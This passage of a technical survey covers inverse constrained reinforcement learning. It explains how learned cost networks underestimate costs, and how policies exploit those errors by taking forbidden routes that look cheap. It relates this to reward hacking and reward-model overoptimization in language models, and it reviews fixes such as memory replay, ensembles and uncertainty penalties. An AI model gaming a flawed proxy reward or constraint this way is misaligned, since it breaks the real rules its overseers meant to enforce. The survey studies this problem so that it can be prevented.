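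1. The price starts at zero and B looks best, with a score of 14. Its learned cost is far over budget, so the price rises.
2. B falls behind C once $14-0.95\lambda$ is less than $13-0.05\lambda$, which happens when $\lambda$ passes 1.11.
3. The policy switches to C. The learned cost is now 0.05, which is under budget, so nothing pushes the price any higher.

At that penalty weight, C scores 12.94 and E scores 11.94. Raising the weight wouldn't put E ahead, because C and E have the same learned cost and so lose the same amount. With the true costs, C would have fallen behind E at a weight of 1 and behind B at a weight of 2, and the policy would have ended up on E.

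By the identity, the policy's true cost of 1 is the sum of a learned cost of 0.05 and an underestimation of 0.95. The policy breaks the rule to gain one more unit of reward than the 12 it would have received from E. If the training data never contain C, the coverage bound gives no useful limit. If one training trajectory in a thousand had used C, and C's learned cost had stayed at 0.05, C would have added only 0.00095 to the average underestimation in training. Multiplying that by the ratio of 1,000 gives 0.95 again.

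This account assumes the policy commits to one route. A policy that can randomize can use the rest of its budget to take B on about 9 percent of trips in training and 6 percent in the new task, as a soft budget usually allows. The true cost in training still stays under 0.1, but in the new task every trip breaks the rule. Further updates to the constraint network might raise the cost it assigns to C, but a frozen constraint is not updated.

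### Errors in the cost value function

The policy usually trains on more than the cost of single steps. Many algorithms also train a cost critic, a network that predicts the total discounted cost that will follow a state or an action. The implementation by Anwar and colleagues has a critic with two layers of 64 units. The critic makes errors even when the costs it learns from are correct.

Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, argue that these errors are a key reason why constrained policies break their limits during training. When a policy is over budget, some algorithms update the critic towards

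$$c + \gamma\,\min_{a'} Q_C(s',a')$$

where $Q_C$ is the critic's prediction and $s'$ the next state. The minimum over noisy predictions is too low on average, for the same reason as with the ten routes. The result becomes the target for the state before it, so the bias travels backwards along the trajectory. If every minimum comes out too low by the same amount $b$, the total bias can grow to $\gamma b/(1-\gamma)$, or $99b$ with $\gamma=0.99$. Other algorithms take no explicit minimum, but they nudge the policy towards actions with low predicted cost, which selects for low errors more gradually.

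Gao, Ding and colleagues trained policies with two standard methods to check whether this happens in practice. CPO limits how far each update can move the policy and how much cost it may add, while PID Lagrangian sets the penalty weight $\lambda$ with a feedback controller. They compared the critic's predictions with the average discounted cost over 1,000 episodes of the current policy. The critics of both methods consistently underestimated the cost in several environments.

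Their remedy, MICE, adds an extra cost near places where the agent has already broken the rule. It keeps a memory of recent unsafe states, in a compressed form, and compares each new state with the ten nearest ones:

$$c^I(s) = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{10}\frac{\xi}{\ell_i^2+\xi}}$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the distance to the $i$-th stored state and $\xi$ is 0.001. The extra cost is largest at the stored states and close to zero far from all of them. The critic trains on $c+\beta c^I$. The weight $\beta$ increases when the critic predicts less cost than the policy's trajectories incur and decreases when it predicts more. It also shrinks over time so that the extra cost eventually disappears.

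Gao, Ding and colleagues tested MICE on four navigation tasks and four running tasks with a speed limit, with six random seeds each. It had considerably fewer violations than the baselines and earned similar or better reward. On the running tasks, the policies stayed within the limit throughout training. The critic's error also moved close to zero. Gao, Ding and colleagues report these results as learning curves, without a table of numbers, so the size of the effect is hard to state exactly.

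To test whether any added cost makes a policy more careful, even if it doesn't correct a bias, they replaced the memory-based cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15. The policies earned less reward, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3, so the benefit depends on where the cost is added. They also trained two cost critics and used the higher prediction, a method adapted from the reinforcement-learning algorithm TD3. This reduced the underestimation but didn't remove it, which they attribute to correlation between the two networks.

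In all these experiments, the environment reports the true cost of every step without noise. In ICRL, the critic learns from $\hat c$ instead, so its error comes on top of the error in the learned cost:

$$\text{true cost} - \text{prediction} = (\text{true cost}-\text{learned cost}) + (\text{learned cost}-\text{prediction})$$

MICE addresses the gap between learned cost and prediction. It would not help with route C, because its memory holds states that received a cost, and C receives as little as E. The rule for filling the memory would also have to change, because MICE stores every state with a positive cost. A feasibility network's output never quite reaches 1, so every state would qualify. For noisy costs, Gao, Ding and colleagues suggest storing states whose expected total cost exceeds a threshold, which averages out single outliers but not an error that makes a whole region look safe.

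### The comparison with reward hacking

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) defines reward hacking as optimizing an imperfect proxy reward in a way that leads to poor performance on the true reward. Constraint exploitation fits this definition closely. For a fixed $\lambda$, the policy maximizes the proxy $r-\lambda\hat c$ when it should maximize $r-\lambda c^*$, so every underestimate adds a bonus of $\lambda$ times its size. At $\lambda = 1.11$, the bonus on route C is about 1.05 units of reward. This bonus puts C in the lead by a full unit, when it would otherwise score 11.89 and lose narrowly to E.

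The overview *AI Finds A Way* (2026) sorts reward hacking into cases where the reward signal is flawed and cases where the environment lacks a constraint its designers assumed it had. It calls the boundary fuzzy because rewards and constraints specify a task together. ICRL is meant to supply the missing constraints, but the constraint function it learns can be flawed in the same way as a reward.

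Anwar and colleagues offer their method as a defense against reward hacking. In their environment LapGridWorld, an agent can move clockwise or anticlockwise along a rectangular track on an 11-by-11 grid. It is meant to go clockwise, and it gets a reward of 3 each time it moves onto a tile with a dollar sign. An agent trained on this reward alone moves back and forth on one dollar tile and collects more reward than the expert, who does full laps. With a constraint learned from the expert, the agent reached expert-level performance.

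The constraint worked here because the nominal policy cheated from the start, so the training data included the cheat and contrasted it directly with the expert's laps. The environment is also tiny. If the track follows the edge of the grid, it has 40 tiles and 80 combinations of tile and action, and the single 200-step demonstration goes around five times, covering every clockwise move. LapGridWorld shows that a learned constraint can block a reward hack that appeared in training, but it gives a policy almost no opportunity to exploit the constraint itself, because few combinations fall outside the data.

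In larger environments, we shouldn't expect to find a proxy that can't be hacked. Skalse and colleagues call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected return can never lower the true expected return. Expected return is linear in occupancy, just like expected cost. If two rewards point in different directions, some change in occupancy raises the expected return of one and lowers that of the other, and when all randomized policies are available, some policy can make that change. A proxy is therefore unhackable only in trivial cases, where one of the rewards is constant or both rank all policies the same way.

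How much harm this does depends on how hard one optimizes. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it in language models. They let a large "gold" reward model stand in for human judgment, trained smaller proxies on its preferences, and optimized against the proxies. In best-of-$n$ sampling, for example, the model writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks one. The gold reward $R$ first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point:

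$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha-\beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The distance $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants. This $\beta$ is not the one in MICE or the maximum-entropy model. With best-of-$n$, the gold reward peaks at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$ and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. The formula, chosen using data up to $n=1{,}000$, correctly predicted results up to $n=60{,}000$.

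Gao, Schulman and Hilton distinguish two causes. Regressional error, which corresponds to the ten routes, comes from selecting on noise. If the proxy differs from the true reward only by independent normal noise, part of the apparent gain is noise, and that part is half when the noise varies as much as the true reward. The true reward still rises with the proxy. Extremal error, which corresponds to route C, occurs when the proxy fails outside its training distribution. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy will prefer very long answers even where length has stopped helping. They think extremal error mostly explains why the gold reward eventually falls.

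They also found that more preference data helps, but no clean law for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They model answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$ and prove that no policy can gain more than

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

in true reward, where $K$ is the allowed KL divergence, $M$ the number of comparisons and $p$ the chance that a given answer is relevant to a prompt. The logarithm appears because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, and the best of many normal draws improves only very slowly with their number. It is the same arithmetic as with the ten routes. There, luck made the lowest estimate fall with the square root of the logarithm of the number of routes, while the true cost stayed where it was.

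In the experiments, a reward model with 70 billion parameters labeled up to 300,000 comparisons for much smaller proxies. The best true reward grew roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, which fits far better than $M$ or $\sqrt M$, though for the smallest proxy it can't be distinguished from $\log M$. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the theoretical ceiling by only 37 percent if every answer is relevant and $K$ isn't the limit.

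An inequality in their proof also applies to costs. With $K$ now the divergence of the policy's occupancy from the training distribution, it gives

$$\sum_{s,a}\rho_\pi(s,a)\,u(s,a) \;\le\; \sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\,u(s,a) + \sqrt{K/2}$$

This bound replaces the largest ratio with an average measure of distance, $K$, so a policy can visit a few rare states more often without making the bound useless. At $\gamma=0.99$, an extra underestimation of 0.001 per step already uses up a total budget of 0.1. To guarantee that it stays below that level, $K$ has to be below two millionths, so the policy would have to behave almost exactly like the training data. If the policy visits anything outside the training coverage, $K$ is infinite and this bound also guarantees nothing.

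### Where the comparison fails

Unlike a reward, a cost affects the policy only near the budget. On the new task, a policy that commits to one route behaves the same whether the learned cost of B is 0.95 or 0.2, and whether that of C is 0.05 or 0.09. If the cost of C were 0.11, the policy would take E. Once a policy is under budget, lowering its learned cost further brings no benefit, so optimization doesn't favor ever larger errors as it would with a flawed reward. If the best policy is under budget even when cost has zero weight in the objective, the exact values of its learned costs have no effect.

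This also makes safety easier to achieve than the theorem of Skalse and colleagues might suggest. A learned cost only has to be high enough, whereas a proxy reward has to rank policies correctly. If $\hat c$ is at least $c^*$ everywhere, every policy that meets the learned constraint also meets the true one, however inaccurate the costs are otherwise. The policy can lose reward, though, and if the learned costs are high everywhere, there may be no policy that fits the budget.

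Noise in the cost estimates alone can lead a policy to violate a constraint. When reward estimates have purely regressional error, optimizing them yields a smaller gain than predicted, but still a gain. With a budget, however, a route with an estimated cost of 0.05 and a true cost of 0.5 violates any limit below 0.5, even if routes with lower estimates have lower true costs on average.

The damage can also come suddenly, from an error in one small region. Gao, Schulman and Hilton averaged over many prompts, and their curves bend gradually, so someone with access to the gold reward could see the peak approaching and stop. But a network can be right about every state outside one small region, and a policy that can reach that region may go there on every trip. In the four-route example, if the reward for C in the new task rises slowly from 8, the policy takes E and breaks no rule up to 11.9,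 but at 12.1 it takes C every time. Its true cost jumps from 0 to 1, while its reward rises by 0.1 and its learned cost is still 0.05.

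## When retraining corrects the errors and when it does not

In the four-route example, the policy keeps benefiting from route C only because nobody updates the constraint network. If the network were still being trained, the policy's trips through C would count as evidence against C.

### How an exploit becomes training data

Suppose training continues on the new task, and the learner also has demonstrations from an expert doing that task. The expert knows that C is forbidden, so it takes E. The correction then works like this:

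1. The policy takes C, which has the highest reward among the routes that fit the budget.
2. The learner runs the policy, and the trips through C become nominal trajectories.
3. C appears in the nominal trajectories but never in the demonstrations, so the next update lowers its feasibility.
4. Once C's learned cost passes 0.1, the policy switches to E. It now matches the expert, and learning stops.

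Nobody has to label C as forbidden, and because the push grows with the policy's visits, training corrects the most heavily exploited errors fastest.

The correction may be small, though. C's true cost is 1, but once its learned cost rises from 0.05 to just above 0.1, the policy stops visiting C and training stops raising the cost. A large update can overshoot that point, and a policy that keeps some randomness will occasionally return to C, so training will raise its cost further. But Anwar and colleagues list an entropy bonus of zero for all their experiments, and their reweighting reduces a step's weight in the update as its feasibility falls. A learned cost of 0.11 is enough to keep this policy away from C, but a slight drift in the network's weights could bring C back under budget.

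The correction also needs the right demonstrations. If the learner has only the old ones, in which the expert takes A, it first raises the cost of C. The policy moves to E, which isn't in the demonstrations either, so the learner raises the cost of E. The policy ends up on A with a reward of 10, although E is permitted and has a reward of 12. Retraining has removed a false-safe error and added a false-forbidden one. People who want to reuse a constraint on a new task will often have only the old demonstrations, because they have no expert for the new task.

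All of this happens in a simulator, where entering a forbidden state does no damage. If a physical robot collects the nominal trajectories, it has to actually enter a forbidden state before each correction of this kind.

### Where the correction stops

More rounds of training on the original task wouldn't correct the cost of C, because C earns less reward than A in that task, which leaves the policy no incentive to visit C.

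Other errors survive because most methods, to save time, train the policy for only a limited number of steps per round. An exploit that takes a long time to discover, such as one that requires a robot to learn a difficult movement first, may never appear in the nominal data. A policy later trained for longer against the finished network could still find it.

Retraining can also make the errors worse. *Learning Constraint Network from Demonstrations via Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Memory Replay* (Peng and Billard, 2024) describes how a badly trained policy enters permitted states, the learner marks them as forbidden, and the next policy gets even worse. To prevent this, the method adds a trajectory to the training data only if its total reward is at least $1+\alpha$ times that of a demonstration from the same starting point. The paper sets $\alpha$ to 0.05 in two of its three environments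 and to zero in the third.

The filter makes sense because a trajectory that earns less reward than the expert is no evidence of a broken rule, but it also misses small exploits. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and an expert who earns a reward of 12 on route E, a trajectory has to earn at least 12.6 to count. Route C earns 13, so it passes. If C earned 12.5, the policy would still prefer it to E, but the learner would discard every trajectory that took it.

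### Forgetting

A corrected error can return in later rounds of retraining, a problem Peng and Billard call constraint forgetting. They illustrate it with a rectangular obstacle. In the first round, the policy drives through the left part of the obstacle, and the learner marks that part as forbidden. In the second round, the policy avoids the left part, so the new data contain no states from there, and noise in the updates can make it look permitted again. By the third round, the policy and the expert take almost the same path, so the same states appear in both sets of data and the updates change the network more or less at random.

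Forgetting happens because a neural network shares weights across states. A table with one entry per state doesn't have this problem.

Peng and Billard observed forgetting when they ran Anwar and colleagues' method in the Point-Obstacle environment. A point robot has to reach a target on the far side of an irregular obstacle, and the only way around is on the right. At iteration 18, the network had marked most of the obstacle as forbidden. By iteration 26, the policy was close to the demonstrations, and the network had stopped marking part of the obstacle as forbidden. At iteration 30, the policy had shifted to the left and was breaking the true constraint.

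Many people would stop at iteration 26 because the policy looks like the expert. But the network they would freeze is worse than the one from iteration 18, and they could not tell this from the policy's behavior.

To fix this, they keep some of the old data. After each round, they rank the states that the network classifies as forbidden by feasibility and store the lowest fifth to half, depending on the environment. These states remain in the training set in later rounds, so the network still trains on examples from regions the policy no longer visits.

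The original update can't easily reuse such data, because its second term is an average over the current policy's trajectories. Peng and Billard therefore train an ordinary classifier to distinguish demonstrated states from the policy's states. They treat this as positive-unlabeled learning, which means learning from examples of one class plus a mixed set without labels. The demonstrated states are known to be permitted, while the policy's states may be either. If every permitted state has the same chance $f$ of being demonstrated, then

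$$P(\text{demonstrated}\,|\,s) = f\cdot P(\text{permitted}\,|\,s)$$

A state is more likely permitted than not when the classifier's output is above 0.5. In practice, the threshold is tuned by hand to 0.2 or 0.3. At 0.2, an ideal classifier marks a state as forbidden only if the policy visits it at least four times as often as the expert, relative to the size of each dataset.

The experiments used three tasks: Point-Obstacle, with 6 demonstrations; Point-Circle, where a robot follows a circle but has to stay between two walls, with 20; and an Ant robot that must not go back past $x=-3$, with 45. Each method was run five times. One measure was how often the policy broke the true constraint. The other was how well the learned forbidden region matched the true one, calculated as the area of their overlap divided by the area of their union.

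In both point-robot environments, the method matched the true region better than Anwar and colleagues' method did and broke the constraint less often. Without the memory, the overlap with the true region in Point-Obstacle kept oscillating from about 2 million training steps on. On the Ant, where the constraint is a single straight line, the memory made little difference, and the full method had no violations by the end. Peng and Billard report the comparison as curves, without exact rates.

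A memory can only preserve what the learner once found. Parts of the learned obstacle remained wrong even with the memory, which the paper attributes to the small number of demonstrations and considers a fundamental difficulty, not a flaw of the algorithm. If the network wrongly marks a permitted state as forbidden and stores it, the stored copy counts as evidence that the state is forbidden in every later round, unless the demonstrations outweigh it.

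### A new body and a new reward

Once the network is frozen, it can't be corrected further. Anwar and colleagues tested this case by transferring the Ant constraint, $x\ge-3$, to the Point robot and to Ant-Broken, the Ant with two disabled legs. The Point robot is rewarded for following a circle of radius 10, which would take it to $x=-10$, well into the forbidden area.

Anwar and colleagues trained each agent against the frozen network with five random seeds. They measured violations in a simulator without the constraint, and reward in one where an episode ends at the first violation. They also trained one agent that ignored constraints, and others with the constraints from their two baselines, the binary classifier and GAIL-Constraint.

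| Constraint used | True violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| From their own method | not given as a number | expert level |
| From the binary classifier | zero | below the unconstrained agent |
| From GAIL-Constraint | zero | below the unconstrained agent |

The unconstrained agent earns nothing after its first violation, yet the two baselines still earned less overall. Their failure is therefore the opposite of constraint exploitation.

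Peng and Billard suggest a more specific cause for the binary classifier's low reward. A classifier can't distinguish the expert from the policy in states they visit equally often, so it outputs 0.5, which gives those permitted states a learned cost of 0.5. Anwar and colleagues describe their cost budget as very small and list it as 0.0 in their table of settings. The policy can never meet that budget, so the penalty weight keeps rising until the cost outweighs the reward.

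Peng and Billard reran the original code on HalfCheetah. The classifier's forbidden region matched the true one about as well as the region from Anwar and colleagues' method did. When they counted only outputs below 0.2 as forbidden, the penalty weight settled and the reward rose to the same level. They conclude that the difference came from how the policy was trained, not from what the network had learned.

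They didn't repeat the transfer experiment, but the same explanation might apply to it, and could even explain why GAIL-Constraint did well on the original Ant but badly in the transfer test. The original training added the logarithm of GAIL-Constraint's output to the reward, so an output of 0.5 on permitted ground only subtracted a constant. In the transfer test, the agent had to get the same output below a tiny budget.

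The good result for Anwar and colleagues' own constraint provides little evidence about false-safe errors outside the training coverage. Moving backwards is easier for the Ant robot, so its early policies had already entered the forbidden area, and the new agents had an incentive to enter the same area. None of them had an incentive to look for a second forbidden zone that training had never reached.

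Jang, Song and Park (2023) found more failures in a study with new objects and new terrain, *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition*. They simulated three robot tasks: carrying an object on a tray without tilting it more than 15 degrees, following a wall at a fixed distance, and wiping a curved surface with enough pressure. Each method learned from 32 demonstrations. They tested the methods in 6,000 tray environments and on 100 new curves for each of the other two tasks. Half of the tray environments had start and goal positions like those in the demonstrations, and half had random ones.

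The method of Anwar and colleagues did about as well as two other baselines with the object from the demonstrations and familiar positions, but the success rates of all three fell sharply with new objects. In wall-following and wiping, its policies broke the true constraint more often than those of Jang and colleagues, whose method had the lowest violation rate in every new environment. The violation rates appear only in charts. For carrying the tray, Jang and colleagues report a success rate of up to 89.1 percent for their method, with a gap of up to 72 percent to the next best method, that of Anwar and colleagues.

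Their explanation is that the baselines' constraints contain parts of the original task. They don't assume that the reward is known, only which features it can depend on. First they infer one overall reward $r$ from the demonstrations and then split it:

$$r(s,a) = r_{\text{task}}(s,a) + r_{\text{rest}}(s,a)$$

The task part is the reward, built only from the chosen features, that comes closest to producing the overall policy on its own. For the tray, these features are the positions of the tray and the goal. The learned cost is whatever the task part can't explain, with its sign reversed. In 100 simple reaching environments, this cost was almost uncorrelated with the true task reward, while the baselines' costs were strongly correlated with it. A cost that depends on the old goal becomes wrong when the goal moves.

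The split depends on someone choosing the right features. Jang and colleagues also set the limit for a new task at the highest cost of any step in the demonstrations, so that no expert step counts as a violation. One unusual expert step can therefore loosen the limit everywhere.

The baseline policies' violations in these tests may be constraint exploitation, but the reported results are not enough to tell. A policy can also violate the true constraint because it failed to satisfy even the learned one. Distinguishing the two would require the learned cost of the same trajectories.

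### Costs and corrected rewards

Jang and colleagues recover the cost as part of a reward and then treat it as a constraint again, although leaving it in the reward would be simpler. *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares the two options for finite environments. Inverse reward correction learns a term $\Delta r$ that makes the expert's policy optimal for $r+\Delta r$, while ICRL learns a cost and adjusts the penalty weight separately for each task.

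The correction is easier to learn. The upper bound on the number of samples needed is larger for ICRL by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 10,000 at $\gamma=0.99$, though the two bounds also contain different constants. ICRL uses the extra samples to estimate where the expert could have earned more, which it needs to determine what to forbid.

The disadvantage appears when the task changes. A correction that was large enough for the old rewards may be too small for the new ones, as with the penalty on the lower bridge, whereas ICRL can raise the penalty weight. Yue and colleagues prove more generally that a change in rewards or dynamics can cancel a correction term, while a transferred cost preserves safety wherever the critical regions of the two environments overlap. These regions contain the actions that would earn more than the expert's behavior.

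In the four-route example, the guarantee covers route B but not route C, which wasn't critical in training. The error on route C is therefore unavoidable, as it is for cell B in the grid. Under a hard constraint, the paper's definition requires zero cost for any action that would not have increased the expert's reward, even with unlimited data. If a later task gave a reward of 20 for route B, the rising penalty weight would move the policy from B to C, which has a reward of 13 and fits the learned budget.

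They also derive a condition on how similar two environments must be for a transferred cost to give a nearly optimal policy. They note that researchers have mostly tested inferred constraints in the environment where they learned them, and that transfer to new environments remains largely unexplored.

### Changed dynamics

The expert and the learner may face different dynamics even before anyone transfers the constraint. Suppose the expert crosses a bridge in strong wind and keeps two meters from the edge, while the learner trains in a simulator without wind. The simulated policy walks along the edge because that path is shorter. From the difference between the two paths, the learner infers that the whole strip is forbidden, although the rule only forbids falling off.

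A mismatch can also cause false-safe errors. If the real robot can reach a dangerous ledge but the simulated one can't jump that far, no nominal policy visits the ledge. The learner then never contrasts the ledge with the demonstrations, so the ledge's cost depends on how the network extrapolates.

*Robust Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Model Misspecification* (2024), by Xu and Liu, reports that a mismatch between training and deployment dynamics can make the inferred constraint much less reliable and lead to unsafe movements. Their method, AR-ICRL, adds an opponent to the simulation to represent errors in the simulated dynamics, and trains a policy that remains safe despite it. It then updates the constraint by comparing this robust policy with the expert. According to Yue and colleagues, the method covers a predefined set of dynamics that vary only to a limited extent.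 An unexpected change after deployment could therefore still fall outside that set.

The same idea had already appeared in reward learning. *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (Viano, Huang and colleagues, 2020) bounds how much performance a learner can lose by how far its transition probabilities differ from the expert's. It also proposes a robust version of maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which performed stably in the paper's tests with mismatched dynamics. However, the bound limits only lost reward, and a policy can lose little reward while breaking a hard constraint on every trip.

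Instead of giving the inferred constraint to a reward-maximizing policy, one can use it to train a safety filter. In *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, Yang and Sibai start with a reference controller that does the task but ignores safety. A second network, the barrier function $B(x)$, is meant to be positive in safe states $x$ and negative in unsafe ones. At each moment, the filter chooses the action closest to the reference controller's that satisfies

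$$\dot B(x,u) + \alpha(B(x)) \ge 0$$

where $\dot B$ is how fast $B$ changes under action $u$, and $\alpha$ is an increasing function that is zero at zero. The system may approach the boundary, but it has to slow down as $B$ gets small, and at $B=0$ it may not go further.

Training the barrier requires states labeled safe or unsafe, and the inferred constraint provides those labels. In the experiments, the barrier is trained only in the last round, on trajectories labeled by the finished constraint network. The barrier therefore inherits the network's mistakes. For example, if the network labels a forbidden region safe, the barrier learns to allow it.

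The filter was tested in simulation on a simple moving robot, a car, a pendulum and a quadrotor. It outperformed two other ways of learning barriers from demonstrations and did about as well as a barrier trained on the true labels, so the inferred labels were good enough for these systems. A filter that stays close to a fixed controller is also less likely to exploit errors in the constraint than a policy that searches for the highest reward. But the comparison provides little evidence of how the filter would perform with a controller that takes the system elsewhere, because the same reference controller shaped both the constraint and the barrier's training data.

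### Training from scratch on a learned reward

The closest parallel to a frozen constraint is a frozen reward model. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) learned rewards from comparisons between pairs of short trajectories. While the reward was still changing, they trained one policy (the sampler) on it, which also supplied new trajectories to compare. They then froze the reward, trained a new policy (the relearner) on it from random initial weights, and scored both policies on the true reward.

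One experiment on HalfCheetah varied how long the sampler trained during reward learning, from 1 million to 8 million steps in total, while keeping the number of comparisons at 2,000. It used ten learned rewards per setting and five relearners per reward. Training the sampler for longer gave better samplers but worse relearners.

McKinney and colleagues suspect that the reward model's training data causes the problem. In an example with 8 million steps, the sampler behaved well most of the time, so nearly all the comparisons were between good trajectories. With 1 million steps, the comparisons also covered bad and mediocre behavior. A relearner starts out moving at random, so a reward model trained mostly on good behavior may guide it poorly at that stage.

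ICRL could have a similar problem. As the nominal policy approaches the expert, the recent trajectories cover less of what a fresh policy would do early in training. Training the policy longer in each round would help find exploits that take time to emerge, but it would also narrow the data's coverage. The parallel isn't exact, because a relearner in ICRL still receives the known reward, and the frozen network only has to identify where it should not go.

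The effect didn't appear everywhere. In a ten-by-ten grid, more sampler training didn't noticeably harm the relearners, even though the learned reward drifted from the true one after about 400,000 steps. McKinney and colleagues also cite a method whose relearners matched the expert. It learns rewards from demonstrations, as ICRL learns constraints.

A larger grid, with two rooms joined by a narrow gap, shows what a relearner can exploit. The agent earns reward for staying in the inner room. The samplers mostly stayed there, so the data contained little from the outer room, and the learned reward was sometimes arbitrarily high there. Some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to nothing. Averaging five reward networks removed these failures without changing the samplers' performance much, so testing only the samplers would not have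 revealed the difference.

Accurate labels on the training data don't solve this. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) trained a network directly on the true reward, using an expert's trajectories in a small grid environment. The network's outputs closely matched the true reward on transitions from that environment, but it had learned a different rule. In a changed environment, an agent following that rule would go to an object that destroys the goal and get a true return of zero.

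How long the new policy trains can matter too. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) repairs flawed rewards and then trains new policies on the results. The new policies came close to the best possible performance in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic, but in glucose monitoring, performance got worse when the policy trained for many more steps than the repair had used. The paper recommends training new policies for the same number of steps as during the repair, though whoever publishes a learned constraint can't enforce that limit on its users.

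For constraints, the evidence is mostly indirect. Anwar and colleagues plot true violations while agents train against a frozen network, but the reward led those agents into an area that the network's training had already covered. None of these studies increases the amount of optimization against a frozen constraint and measures true violations in places that the network's training never reached. Researchers could test this by freezing a network, training new policies on rewards that lead to those places, and recording the learned and true costs as the policies train.

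## Uncertainty penalties and ensembles

Someone reusing a frozen constraint network can still make the policy more cautious by raising the learned cost where the network is probably wrong. Since the true cost is unknown, they need another way to tell where those errors are likely.

The usual sign is disagreement. An ensemble is a group of networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights. Where the data determine the cost, the members should give similar values. Elsewhere, each member extrapolates differently, and the values spread out. The pessimistic cost adds this spread to the average:

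$$\hat c_{\text{pess}}(s,a) = \bar c(s,a) + k\,\sigma(s,a)$$

Here $\bar c$ is the mean of the members' learned costs, $\sigma$ is their standard deviation, and $k$ sets the degree of caution. A worst-case variant uses the members' highest cost instead.

### Five networks for the four routes

Suppose five networks replace the single one in the four-route example. The budget is still 0.1, and in the new task C earns 13, E earns 12 and A earns 10.

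| Route | Learned costs of the five members | Mean | Pessimistic cost ($k=2$) | Highest | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0 |
| C | 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 1 |
| E | 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 |

With the mean alone, C fits the budget and the policy takes it. With $k=2$ or the worst-case variant, neither C nor E fits, so the policy chooses A. It breaks no rule, but it earns two units less than it would have on E, which was safe. The penalty can't distinguish C from E because the training data contain neither.

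If all five members give C a cost of 0.05, the spread is zero. The pessimistic cost and the highest cost are then both 0.05, and the policy takes C on every trip.

Even when the members disagree, the pessimistic cost rules out C only if the policy commits to one route. C's pessimistic cost is only 0.15, although its true cost is 1, so a policy that mixes routes can take C on 56 percent of trips and A on the rest without exceeding the budget. Keeping the true cost of such mixtures below 0.1 would require $k$ to be above 7.

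The demonstrations help little in choosing $k$ because they set only an upper limit. At $k=13$, even A, which the expert took, no longer fits the budget. Setting a lower limit would require labeled examples of forbidden behavior, which the learner doesn't have.

Several recent proposals use a different formula. One of them, *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026), shrinks the estimated value of an action by a factor that depends on the disagreement, whereas the linear version subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation. The equivalent for a cost would be to scale it up, which does little when the cost is close to zero. Multiplying C's mean cost by $1+2\sigma$, for example, raises it only from 0.05 to 0.055.

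### Penalties with and without observed costs

An agent that observes its costs can calculate how large the penalty has to be. The method in *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* (2024) counts how often the agent has tried each action and puts a confidence interval around the observed cost. In the textbook version for costs between 0 and 1, the interval extends $\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2n)}$ to either side after $n$ observations and excludes the true average with probability at most $\delta$. For 100 observations and $\delta=0.05$, this distance is about 0.14.

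*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) proves a similar result for an agent that is uncertain about how its environment works. Adding an uncertainty penalty to the cost gives an upper bound on the policy's cost under any plausible model of the environment. The agent can use this bound instead of searching for the model with the highest cost, which is intractable.

Neither calculation carries over to ICRL, because the learner never observes a cost. Even after a thousand nominal trips through C, it would have no labels. The spread of an ensemble has to be used in place of a confidence interval, with no guarantee that the spread is wide enough.

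Researchers also use ensembles for the cost critic, which predicts total future cost. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the highest prediction of four critics, so that a single low prediction can't make an action look safe. The paper calls this a heuristic. In ICRL, this approach would have the same limit as MICE, because it can't correct the learned costs.

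### A distribution from a single network

Liu and colleagues introduced variational inverse constrained reinforcement learning with their benchmark. The method measures uncertainty with a single network, which takes less computation to train than five. For each state and action, the network outputs a distribution over possible feasibility values.

They use the Beta distribution, which covers the numbers from 0 to 1 and has two positive parameters, $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$. Its mean is $\alpha_1/(\alpha_1+\alpha_2)$. Roughly, $\alpha_1$ counts evidence that the action is permitted and $\alpha_2$ counts evidence that it isn't, so a larger total makes the distribution narrower.

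Training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_q\big[\log p(\mathcal{D}\,|\,\phi)\big] - \sum_{(s,a)\in\mathcal{D}} D_{\text{KL}}\big[q(\phi\,|\,s,a)\,\|\,p(\phi)\big]$$

where $\phi$ is the feasibility, $q$ the distribution from the network and $p(\phi)$ a prior, which is also a Beta distribution. The expression is an approximation to Bayes' rule. The first term is the maximum-entropy likelihood from earlier, averaged over possible feasibilities. The second keeps the network's output close to the prior. It replaces the regularizer of Anwar and colleagues, and it limits how far the width of the distribution, as well as its mean, can move.

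A policy that averages over this distribution ignores its width. For example, distributions with parameters (190, 10) and (19, 1) both have a mean feasibility of 0.95, so both give an average cost of 0.05, although their standard deviations are 0.015 and 0.048 respectively. Expected total cost is a sum of such averages, so a policy with a budget for expected cost treats the two alike.

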